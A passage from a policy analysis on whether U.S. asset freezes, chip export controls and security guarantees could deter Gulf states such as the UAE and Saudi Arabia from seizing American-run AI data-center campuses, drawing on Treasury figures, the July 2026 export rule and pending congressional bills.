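A trillion dollars is more believable as an estimate of everything Emiratis own in the United States. UAE Preferred's *UAE’s $1.4T US Investment Accelerating, Says Ambassador Al Otaiba* puts the country's sovereign funds at more than $2 trillion, so the claim would imply that about half of that is in America. This is close to the share of new investment that Belbagi reports for the region's funds. Officials most likely took a rough estimate of all Emirati assets in the United States and called it direct investment. If so, the Commerce Department repeated the UAE's figure without checking it against its own.

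### What the Treasury can see

Ordinary holdings of stocks and bonds are recorded separately. The U.S. Treasury surveys foreign holdings of American securities every June and publishes monthly estimates for its own debt in *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities*.

| | Headline pledge | US securities on record, June 2025 | US government debt, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $333 billion | $118.6 billion |
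| Saudi Arabia | Almost $1 trillion | $361 billion | $140.3 billion |
| Qatar | $1.2 trillion of "economic exchange" | Under $314 billion | Under $117.6 billion |

The figures for Qatar are upper limits. The Treasury names only the largest holders, and Qatar is not among them, so it must hold less than the smallest holder named. Shares made up $231 billion of the UAE's securities and $215 billion of Saudi Arabia's.

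These records can miss a large part of a country's holdings because the Treasury collects its data from institutions in the United States, which often don't know who the final owner is. U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities as of June 30, 2025* (2026) gives the example of a German who buys an American security and leaves it with a Swiss bank. The Swiss bank holds it through an American bank, which knows only its Swiss client, so the statistics record the holding as Swiss. An Abu Dhabi fund's holdings would likewise be missing from the UAE's total if the fund used a custodian in London or Luxembourg, or invested through a company in the Cayman Islands.

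The records can also overstate what a government has at stake. They assign assets by the owner's legal residence, so the UAE's total includes the savings of private people and companies in Dubai, many of them foreign. A ruler might not care much if Washington froze those savings.

The $38.1 billion of direct investment and the $333 billion of securities add up to about $371 billion, though the two figures are from different years. That is a reasonable low estimate of Emirati assets in the United States, and the officials' $1 trillion is a reasonable high one. Even the low estimate is almost ten times the estimated cost of the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE.

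### How a freeze works

American presidents freeze foreign property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, known as IEEPA. The procedure is quick:

1. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Courts rarely second-guess this judgment.
2. The president signs an order blocking the property of a foreign government, or of particular agencies, companies and people. No judge has to approve it first, and it can take effect the same day.
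3. Every bank, broker and company in the United States that holds the property must stop the owner from selling, moving or using it. The owner keeps the title.
4. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control writes the detailed rules and can license exceptions.
5. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it earlier, but the president can veto that, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses.

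The power covers any property under American jurisdiction in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. That would include Mubadala's shares, G42's data centers and Sheikh Tahnoun's private investments. It also covers much of what the statistics miss, because an American security in a Luxembourg account is usually held through a chain of custodians that includes a New York bank. In 2014 Clearstream, a Luxembourg depository, paid about $152 million to settle an American case over $2.8 billion of securities it had held in New York for Iran's central bank.

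A president could freeze most of the UAE's American assets within a day of a seizure. But IEEPA does not require a freeze, so it does not bind the president in the way Schelling recommended. A Gulf ruler would have to guess how the president would react, and might hope to settle the matter with a phone call.

### Confiscation and the courts

Confiscation is much harder. Congress added a power to confiscate to IEEPA in 2001, but it applies only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only against those who planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. If Emirati soldiers shot at American troops from Al Dhafra, that could reasonably be called an attack on the United States, but it would be a stretch to say the same if they took over a data center and sent the staff home. The war with Iran doesn't make the power available against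 the UAE either, because the UAE has been on the American side.

The Trading with the Enemy Act allows confiscation in wartime. Otherwise Congress would have to pass a new law, as it did in 2024 to let the president confiscate Russian state assets.

Washington can, however, trade frozen assets for something it wants. The Supreme Court allowed such a bargain over Iran's money in 1981, and described the frozen assets as a "bargaining chip" for the president. After a campus seizure, the obvious bargain would be to release the money in return for the seized chips or compensation.

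Sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not normally judge another state, would constrain the companies more than the president. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 limits lawsuits against foreign governments and creditors' attempts to seize their property, but the United States does not in practice treat it as a limit on a presidential freeze. Lawyers disagree about whether international law protects a central bank's reserves from such a freeze, but that would probably not delay one.

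A company would have a hard time recovering its losses in court. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act has an exception for property taken in violation of international law, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the exception does not apply when a government takes property from its own nationals. If G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE, the exception probably wouldn't help OpenAI, which would have to sue over a broken commercial contract instead.

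Winning a lawsuit would not guarantee access to Gulf assets either. The act gives special protection to a foreign central bank's own reserves. Since 1983, American courts have also presumed that a state-owned company is separate from the state, so a judgment against the UAE would not automatically reach shares held by Mubadala. The main threat is therefore the president's power to freeze assets, and lawsuits add little to it in the short run.

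### What would a freeze cost the host?

While a freeze lasts, the host loses the use of the frozen assets but still owns them. Its shares still rise and fall with the market, and blocked cash normally earns interest. H should therefore be set below the full value of the assets.

Suppose Washington freezes $371 billion for five years, and the host borrows the same amount elsewhere at an interest rate two percentage points above what the frozen assets earn. The freeze would cost the host about $7.4 billion a year, or $37 billion over the five years. If Washington froze $1 trillion, the officials' figure, the five-year cost would be $100 billion.

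| Assets frozen | Cost of a five-year freeze | Expected cost if punishment is 50 percent likely |
|---|---|---|
| $371 billion | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $50 billion |

The hardware in the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE costs about $7.6 billion, so the threat of a freeze should be enough to protect it even on the low estimate. The hardware for the full gigawatt costs $37.9 billion, and the threat would not be enough to protect that on the low estimate. For the whole 5 GW campus, the hardware cost is roughly $190 billion, and money alone would not clearly deter a seizure on either estimate. These hardware costs are only a stand-in for G, which might be much higher.

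These cost estimates are probably too low. A government that had just seized American property might be unable to borrow $371 billion at a reasonable rate. The Emirati dirham and the Saudi riyal are pegged to the dollar, and a central bank that loses access to its dollars may be unable to defend the peg. The freeze might also last for decades. If the host expected never to get the money back, H would be close to the full $371 billion, and the deterrent would be about ten times stronger than in the table.

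Washington would deter a seizure more effectively if the host believed a freeze would last until the host returned the campus, because a host that expects a deal within a year or two has much less to fear.

### The Saudi threat of 2016

A country can try to sell its American assets before the United States freezes them. In 2016, Congress was considering a bill to let families of people killed on September 11 sue Saudi Arabia in American courts. That April, The New York Times reported that the Saudi foreign minister, Adel al-Jubeir, had told lawmakers the kingdom might have to sell up to $750 billion in American assets before courts could freeze them.

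Economists doubted the kingdom would sell. A fast sale would have pushed down the price of the Saudis' remaining assets, and the kingdom needed dollars to support its currency. In May Jubeir denied making a threat and said he had only warned that the law would damage investors' confidence. The same month the Treasury published the kingdom's holdings of US government debt for the first time in decades. They came to $116.8 billion, so most of the $750 billion, if the kingdom held that much, would have had to come from other assets.

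Congress passed the bill, and President Obama vetoed it, partly because other countries might respond by allowing lawsuits against the United States. On 28 September Congress overrode the veto by 97 votes to 1 in the Senate and 348 to 77 in the House. Saudi Arabia did not sell heavily afterwards. Its holdings of US government debt had fallen during 2016, when low oil prices were forcing the kingdom to spend its reserves, but they later recovered and stood at $140.3 billion in May 2026. In August 2025 a court rejected another Saudi attempt to have the families' lawsuit dismissed.

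The episode suggests that threatening to sell gives a Gulf state little power over Washington. Together, Saudi Arabia and the UAE hold about $259 billion of US government debt, less than 1 percent of the amount outstanding in mid-2025. Other buyers could absorb that, perhaps with some help from the Federal Reserve.

A state preparing for a seizure would sell to reduce its own exposure, and any damage to the American market would be incidental. Even $750 billion could be sold over several years. The Treasury publishes each month's data about six weeks after the month ends, so sales at the start of a month might not show up for ten weeks. A gradual sale would also look much like ordinary money management. In March 2026, as the war with Iran cut oil exports, Saudi Arabia and the UAE reduced their holdings of US government debt by nearly $17 billion, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia, UAE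 trim US debt holdings by nearly $17 billion*. Yet the Saudi central bank's total reserves rose that month to a six-year high, so even that sale was not clearly a sign of distress.

Liquid assets such as government bonds are the least reliable part of the hostage. A smelter in Oklahoma or a gas terminal in Texas is much more reliable, because the owner can't move it and would need months to find a buyer.

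### Gulf money in American AI companies

Stakes in private companies are also hard to sell quickly, and Gulf investors now have many of them in AI. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it joined a group led by the asset manager BlackRock in buying Aligned Data Centers at a $40 billion valuation. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s money man pledges accelerated US investment* reports that Sheikh Tahnoun's new financial company, Judan, has bought a majority of Alpha Wave Global, a Miami firm with investments in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mubadala's asset management arm has helped fund the self-driving car company Waymo and the data center builder Crusoe. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic.

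Freezing these stakes would hurt the AI companies' future fundraising but would not take back money already invested. When MGX buys new shares in OpenAI, OpenAI gets the money and spends it. A later freeze would stop MGX from selling the shares, and OpenAI would lose an investor for its next funding round. That loss would matter more to OpenAI than to most companies because it needs tens of billions of dollars for data centers.

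The larger damage would come from companies that Gulf owners control. Under the Treasury's 50 percent rule, a freeze extends automatically to any company in which blocked owners together hold half or more. MGX's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are far below that threshold. But Mubadala's stake in GlobalFoundries was well above it in 2025, so a freeze on Mubadala would make it illegal for American customers and banks to deal with GlobalFoundries, which supplies the US military. Judan owns 50.1 percent of Alpha Wave, so an order covering Judan would also block Alpha Wave, though much of the money Alpha Wave manages may belong to others.

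The Treasury could avoid most of this by licensing GlobalFoundries to operate as usual while Mubadala's dividends went into a blocked account. It would probably have the license ready before announcing the freeze. But if every company with a Gulf investor asked for an exception and many got one, the host would conclude that Washington wasn't willing to accept much economic harm.

Other foreign investors would also be watching. Foreigners held $35.3 trillion of American securities in June 2025, and the UAE's recorded share was under 1 percent. If a freeze made the other holders even slightly more nervous, it could cost the United States more than it cost the UAE. This is probably the strongest reason for a host to doubt that Washington would go through with it. But most investors do not run governments that might seize an American data center, so they may see little risk to themselves in a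 freeze imposed in response to a seizure.

Gulf shareholdings also deter seizure slightly even if Washington does nothing. If G42 cut off OpenAI's computing, MGX's shares in OpenAI would lose value, and Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both Emirati companies. This loss belongs in C in the seizure condition because it is certain. It is probably small compared with the value of a large campus, since MGX owns only a small part of OpenAI and OpenAI has other data centers.

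### Matching the campus with data centers in America

Under one Emirati promise, the wealth the United States could withhold would grow with the size of the AI campuses in the UAE. As the White House described it in May 2025, the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. When the Commerce Department eased export controls for the UAE in July 2026, it announced that the UAE had reaffirmed this promise (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

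If the UAE kept the promise in full, each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be matched by one in the United States. At Epoch AI's cost figure for Stargate UAE, 5 GW of American data centers would be worth roughly $190 billion, about half of the UAE's recorded U.S. assets today. The UAE could not sell them quietly in the weeks before a seizure. Because H would grow along with G, the deterrent would not weaken simply because the campus grew.

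The word "finance" weakens this a good deal. If Emirati investors put up a fifth of the $190 billion and American banks lent the rest, the Emirati stake would be only $38 billion, and a freeze that disrupted payments would also hurt the banks. The UAE might also count money it spends buying stakes in existing data centers, such as Aligned's. Those stakes would give Washington something to freeze but would add no new computing.

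The known Emirati data centers in the United States are still small. The Texas and New York sites that Patel and colleagues counted in 2025 together have less than half the capacity of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, though G42 has since added computing clusters in several states. To make the promise useful as a deterrent, Washington could hold back each batch of chips until the matching investment in the United States was in place. That has been harder since July, because approved Emirati recipients no longer need individual licenses.

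### Promises in wartime

The war with Iran has strained all these commitments. Al Otaiba wrote to American businesses in March 2026 that the $1.4 trillion plan would stay on track and even speed up, as reported in *UAE to stand by $1.4 trillion US investment pledge* (Combs, 2026). By September, the renewed fighting was holding back efforts by Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE to earn more from sources other than oil, according to *Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies* (Ahmed, 2026).

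Later that month, PressTV's *War on Iran threatens Persian Gulf states’ $4 trillion commitments to US* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries might put spending at home ahead of their American commitments. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, so this is weak evidence of a formal review. The funds' behavior so far suggests otherwise. Martin's *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (2026) found that in October they were on track for one of their busiest years ever.

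If money gets tight, a host would drop its pledges first, which would barely change H. Selling existing American assets to pay for reconstruction or weapons would reduce H. But a government needs ready cash more in wartime than in peacetime, so freezing its remaining assets would hurt more per dollar. A host that had spent half its American reserves on air defense might fear losing the rest more than it had previously feared losing all of them.

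## Does dependence on future American chips deter seizure?

A host that seized a campus would keep the chips inside it but could lose access to every later American chip. Nvidia introduces a new generation about once a year, and operators usually replace their chips every few years. After a cutoff, the host would be left with aging chips while its rivals bought better ones.

The host would have few other suppliers. American companies design nearly all the advanced AI chips sold outside China, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of them. US export law covers these chips because it extends to foreign products made with American technology, so the host couldn't get around a cutoff by buying directly from TSMC.

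### What a cutoff would cost

A host cut off from American chips would lose less than its chip budget, because it would keep the money it had planned to spend. Suppose it plans to spend $10 billion a year on American chips that are worth $13 billion to it. A cutoff would cost it the difference, $3 billion a year. If the cutoff were permanent and the host discounted the future at 10 percent a year, the loss would add $30 billion to F, the value of the future dealings it would lose by seizing the campus.

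Substitutes reduce the host's loss from a cutoff. If the host could spend the same $10 billion on Chinese chips worth $11 billion to it, a cutoff would cost it only $2 billion a year, or $20 billion in all. If AI became so useful that a year's American chips were worth $30 billion and the host had no substitute, the total loss would be $200 billion. But the chips already on the campus would then also be worth more to seize.

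Much of the computing planned for the Abu Dhabi campus is for American companies. If their chips stopped arriving, the host would lose the rent on land, buildings and power, which is much less than the value of the computing.

### From licenses to a standing permission

Gulf buyers have needed American permission for advanced AI chips since 2023. That August, Washington told Nvidia it needed licenses to sell its best chips to some Middle Eastern countries. In October the Commerce Department put the requirement into its regulations, using country groups it had drawn up for other purposes. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in a group the department watches for missile technology. Officials then judged each proposed sale separately.

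In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, just before the president's visit to the Gulf. But an older license requirement stayed in force and approvals came slowly, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). American companies got permission sooner than Gulf ones. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE.

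G42 and Humain got their approvals later that month, almost certainly for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The reports can also be read as 35,000 between the two companies, but Just Security describes the approval as enough to fill a 100 MW data center in each country. Humain's October 2026 plan for about 27,000 chips and 84 MW implies roughly 3 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate 35,000 chips would need about 109 MW.

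The approvals came with security and reporting requirements, and the Commerce Department reportedly granted them only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. They also covered far fewer chips than the two companies had hoped for. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, matching its reported one-fifth share of the 500,000-chip import quota, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42.

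Case-by-case licensing gave Washington many chances to ask for something in return. It also gave the Emiratis reason to doubt that good behavior would bring them chips, and Just Security reports that they were growing frustrated.

### What the July 2026 rule permits

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a favored group that includes longstanding NATO allies. The move alone would have ended the license requirement for advanced chips. The department therefore wrote the UAE back into the requirement by name, and then exempted a list of recipients. The Federal Register gives the terms:

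| Recipient | License needed for advanced chips? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | No | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company | No | 6 April 2027, unless the department gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | None |
| MGX | Yes, but the department intends to review applications favorably | |
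| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless the department adds them to the list | |

The rule doesn't limit the number of chips, but the exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. A ministry therefore could not lawfully import chips for a state-owned company that isn't on the list. To join it, a company applies to the Commerce Department, which consults the State Department and the president's national security adviser and decides within 30 days.

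The department expects about 50 fewer license applications a year under the rule, counting chips and everything else it covers. Officials have therefore lost roughly that many chances a year to delay a shipment or attach a condition.

The exemption for the armed forces could matter in a seizure. The license requirement applies to transfers between users inside the UAE as well as to imports, but if soldiers took over OpenAI's chips, the new user would already be approved. Under the rule's wording, the transfer might not violate the license requirement, though Washington would have other grounds for responding.

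### Will G42 become an American company?

The rule gives G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies". If they don't, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The rule does not define "U.S. company", so becoming one might mean moving a headquarters, registering in Delaware or selling most of the shares to Americans.

Emirati officials have reportedly promised the last of these. Just Security quotes a pledge that G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". In July The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Hancock still described G42 as backed by Abu Dhabi in mid-November, so it had probably not sold control by then. Selling a majority of a company this important to the state within four months would also be difficult,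 although Microsoft and Silver Lake already have minority stakes.

If a real sale gave Americans most of G42, and G42 owned the chips in Stargate UAE, the UAE could no longer present a seizure as a dispute between an Emirati landlord and its tenant. American shareholders would press Washington to respond, which would raise q, the chance of punishment. But the UAE would also gain more by seizing the chips, because it would no longer own most of them through G42.

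The worst outcome for deterrence would be for G42 to convert only on paper, registering in the United States while Sheikh Tahnoun kept control of its decisions. If the Commerce Department accepted that and removed the deadline, the host would have the same control over the chips as before, and Washington would have lost its best opportunity to reconsider.

Letting the approval expire would mainly stop G42 from getting more chips for itself without a license, so G42 has a reason to bring in as many as it can before April. It would not stop Stargate UAE altogether, since OpenAI and Oracle could import chips in their own names.

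### Did Washington give away its leverage?

Just Security, an online forum on national security law and policy, argues that the administration gave away control over computing power and got little in return. The UAE seems to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. Washington had limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers through conditions on individual licenses, so those limits disappeared for recipients that no longer needed a license.

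The text of the rule supports a less alarming reading, because commercial recipients still need approval by name and the approvals for the two Emirati companies on the list expire. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed "inaccurate" commentary on the rule. His company benefits from the rule, so his objection is weak evidence that the rule is safe.

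A new rule has also restored some of the control over Chinese users. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that since 19 November 2026, overseas data centers have needed a license to supply companies based in China with more than a set amount of computing. The limit is 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s if the points are the department's usual measure. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the rule's main targets are in Southeast Asia, but that Nvidia plans to apply it to servers worldwide.

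These measures mostly concern China. A campus seizure raises a different problem, which is whether the host would believe a threat to cut off its chip supply. The July rule changed what Washington must do to carry out that threat.

### Refusing a license and revoking a permission

When every chip shipment needs a license, Washington can punish a host by leaving the next application unprocessed. The chips don't arrive, and officials need not announce a penalty or even admit to one. A host can easily believe this threat because it has already seen ordinary bureaucratic delays hold up shipments.

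Washington has to act openly to stop chips going to an approved recipient, but doing so is legally easy. Export-control rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The July rule took effect four days before its official publication, and the Commerce Department could reverse it just as fast. The department can also act by letter, as it did in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that sales of its H20 chip to China would need a license.

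The department could also leave the rule in place and put G42 on the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations that need a license for American goods. The Federal Register says that approval under the July rule does not override such restrictions. Washington could therefore cut off G42 without stopping Microsoft's chips, and so avoid a fight with the American companies approved under the rule.

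If soldiers took over a campus, Washington would almost certainly use one of these powers. A president who let Nvidia keep supplying the host would look absurd. The chipmakers would probably stop deliveries anyway, since they have other customers waiting. A cutoff would also harm the United States less than freezing Gulf assets would, so it is a more believable threat, although it may do the host less damage.

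The July rule weakens deterrence more in small disputes. In the earlier example, American chips are worth a net $3 billion a year to the host, or $30 billion in present value. Suppose the host could gain $400 million by demanding priority on the campus for its own work. Under licensing, it might expect a 40 percent chance that Washington would refuse half a year's chips, an expected loss of $600 million, so it would not make the demand. If Washington can only revoke the whole permission, the host may put the chance of that at 1 percent, because few presidents would do it over a scheduling dispute. The expected loss is then $300 million, and the host makes the demand.

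Washington could still ask Nvidia privately to slow deliveries, but Nvidia would have to agree. The company has some means of its own to slow them. Faisal reports that it now wants customer lists from neoclouds (firms that buy its chips and rent out the computing) before it allocates chips to them, and that it can take chips back if a data center runs late.

The April deadline would restore the old arrangement for G42. If the Commerce Department does nothing, the approval ends. But renewal currently depends on G42's nationality, not on how the host treats the campus. Washington could make the deadline a much better deterrent by renewing the approval one year at a time, and only if the host leaves foreign operators in control of their machines. The same condition would make sense for the armed forces, which are the part of the host government most likely to carry out a seizure and whose permission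 has no end date.

### Would the chips keep coming anyway?

The strength of the threat also depends on p, the chance that the host loses its chips even if it leaves the campus alone.

American politics is one reason to expect a cutoff. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company tied to Trump's family to make its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Just Security writes that the rule may be vulnerable if leadership in Washington changes. An Emirati official could reasonably conclude that the permission might not last beyond January 2029, when the next presidential term begins.

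Suppose a cutoff of American chips would cost the host $30 billion, and the host puts the chance of a cutoff at 95 percent if it seizes the campus and 10 percent if it doesn't. A seizure then adds 85 percentage points to the chance of a cutoff and $25.5 billion to the host's expected loss. If the host comes to believe that the next president is 60 percent likely to stop the chips even without a seizure, a seizure adds only 35 points, or $10.5 billion. Washington's threat then deters less than half as much, even though the host still thinks a cutoff is 95 percent likely after a seizure.

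Dependence on Nvidia adds some uncertainty too. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left the company in November 2026, Gulf governments worried that the upheaval might make Washington slower to approve exports, according to Hancock. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, thought the partnerships would survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honor its existing contracts but to check more carefully how customers used the chips.

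### Saudi Arabia still has to ask

The July rule did not ease licensing requirements for Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licenses, as do American companies that want to send chips there. The rule approves xAI only for the UAE, so the 500 MW data center xAI plans with Humain would need separate permission.

Humain's next step is about 27,000 chips. Washington approved 35,000 in November 2025, so that approval might cover the step if Humain has not already used too much of it. But more than nine-tenths of the 600,000 chips that Humain said it would buy would need later approvals, which Washington could withhold by not answering the applications.

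The threat to withhold chips is therefore easier to carry out against Saudi Arabia than against the UAE. But the Saudis may be less confident that good behavior will be rewarded, because they have seen the UAE get better terms. Just Security doubts that Washington can keep favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and expects other governments to ask for the same treatment. Before most of the chips arrive, Washington could therefore offer Humain an approval like G42's in return for clear rules about who controls the Saudi campuses.

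### Chinese chips

China is the obvious alternative supplier, but in 2025 it did not have enough chips available to make up for an American cutoff. In June of that year, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, most or all of them for customers in China. Even if each had matched an H100, the whole year's output would have fallen short of the 253,000 H100-equivalents planned for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

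Huawei has been expanding since then. Public figures for Chinese exports in 2026 are scarce, but Chinese companies' behavior suggests that China has few AI chips to spare. They have been renting advanced chips in data centers abroad, and Huang acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). China would have less need for rented or smuggled chips if it had a large surplus of good ones.

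American restrictions on China probably also help keep Chinese chips out of the Gulf. Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to Chinese customers and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Those customers need Huawei's chips instead, which leaves fewer for export.

China might still supply chips to a Gulf host for political reasons. A few tens of thousands of chips would be a small sacrifice if they helped draw the UAE away from the United States. In return, the host could rent Chinese companies time on the Nvidia chips it had seized, which would make the campus more valuable to seize.

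Huawei's chips do not combine well with Nvidia's because they use different software and networking. The host could not use them as spares for an Nvidia cluster, and its engineers would have to adapt their programs. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate American export rules. The warning discourages a host that wants Nvidia chips too, but it would do little to deter one that had already lost access to them.

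For now, Chinese chips would offset some of the harm from a cutoff of American chips, but not most of it. This could change within a few years, and a host planning a seizure might reasonably wait until it did.

### Stockpiles and smuggled chips

The host could instead stockpile American chips before a seizure. The July rule makes this legal for approved recipients, since it doesn't limit how many chips they can buy. Nvidia's allocation policy makes it harder in practice, because a buyer that has to explain who its customers are and how much capacity they need will have trouble getting 100,000 chips to stockpile.

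Stockpiling chips is also expensive, because stored chips earn nothing and lose value as newer models come out. A host that wanted more chips on its soil would do better to install and use them, which would look exactly like the growth Washington has approved. Spare parts are more practical to store because they cost less and would keep the seized machines working for longer.

Smugglers could supply some chips after a cutoff. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If a Gulf host could get 140,000 chips, each equivalent to an H100, they would provide a little over half the computing planned for the first 200 MW. But the host would have to compete with Chinese buyers at high prices, and it would probably get the chips in small, mixed lots,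 whereas a large training cluster needs thousands of matching chips with fast connections between them.

Gulf investors are also funding computing elsewhere. Just Security notes that MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data center whose main tenant is the French AI company Mistral, and interprets this as interest in keeping options outside the American and Chinese systems. A share in a French data center would be a poor replacement for a campus at home if its hardware were American, because Washington could pressure the operator to cut off the host state's access.

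The value of the seized chips would also depend on Nvidia's support. Without its spare parts and software updates, a seized cluster would lose capacity as components failed. If someone could disable the chips remotely, a seizure might yield almost nothing, but Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches.

### The bills before Congress

Congress will probably put some chip controls into law, though the final wording could still change. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill, and Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval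 was the last one needed to include them, Faisal reports, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chip sales. If that power extends to the Gulf, it would affect Saudi Arabia much more than the UAE, because the UAE's G42 doesn't need a license. Either Congress or the Commerce Department could then block sales to Saudi Arabia's Humain, which would give the Saudis another reason to doubt that their chips will come.

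The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that China needs to make advanced chips, including those made by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner countries would have 150 days to align their own controls. If the act worked, it would slow Huawei's growth and keep a Gulf host dependent on American suppliers for longer. It might do the most of the three bills to deter a seizure, although that is not its purpose.

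The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way of tracking advanced chips abroad. That could mean inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

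Location tracking is designed to catch smugglers. It might not reveal a seizure, because the chips could stay in the same building while someone else took control of what they ran. Tracking would be more useful if the host moved the chips to one of the mountain sites that Emirati officials have considered.

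## Would the United States withdraw its protection from a host that seized a campus?

The Gulf states rely on American air defenses to stop Iranian missiles, and in 2026 Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at them. A host that seized a campus might face the next attack with fewer interceptors and no American forces. But a withdrawal would also hurt the United States, because its forces use Gulf bases against Iran.

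### What Washington has promised

No Gulf state has a Senate-approved defense treaty with the United States, unlike Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies. The Gulf states instead have statements, orders and agreements that U.S. presidents made on their own authority.

In September 2024 President Biden recognized the UAE as a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India shared. The status allows for joint training, exercises and closer military cooperation. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024), Biden also affirmed an American commitment to the UAE's "security and territorial defense". The statement does not specify how American forces would respond to an attack on the country, and it does not bind Biden's successors.

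Trump made a much stronger promise to Qatar on 29 September 2025. Under his executive order *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, the United States "shall regard any armed attack" on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to US peace and security, and shall take "all lawful and appropriate measures" in response, including military ones if necessary. An AI campus could reasonably count as critical infrastructure.

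Trump's executive order on Qatar promises about as much as Washington promises its NATO allies, according to Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Order Pledging to Defend Qatar’s Security*, but Congress had no formal part in it and Qatar made no public promise in return. Nobody can enforce the order in court, and the next president could easily reverse it, according to CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*.

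The order arguably binds the United States under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to a public declaration that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific, because it found that France had meant to bind itself. Just Security notes that the word "shall" in Trump's order could show a similar intention. Even so, the president would decide which measures were "appropriate" and might only issue a stern statement.

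The United States promised Saudi Arabia less protection than it promised Qatar. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) summarizes the Strategic Defense Agreement that Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed that November. The agreement makes it easier for American arms companies to work in the kingdom, and the Saudis will help pay American military costs. Trump also approved future deliveries of F-35 fighters. The summary mentions no duty to defend the kingdom, and the White House would probably have advertised one. Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, a status that brings privileges but no security commitment, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*.

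| Host | Document | What Washington promised | Duty to fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Joint statement, September 2024 | A commitment to its security, with training and access to arms | No |
| Qatar | Executive order, September 2025 | To treat an attack as a threat to the United States and take "appropriate" measures | Only as the president sees fit, and only until a president revokes the order |
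| Saudi Arabia | Strategic Defense Agreement, November 2025 | Easier arms sales and closer cooperation | None in the White House's summary |
| Bahrain | Executive agreement, 2023 | To consult at senior levels after an attack | No |

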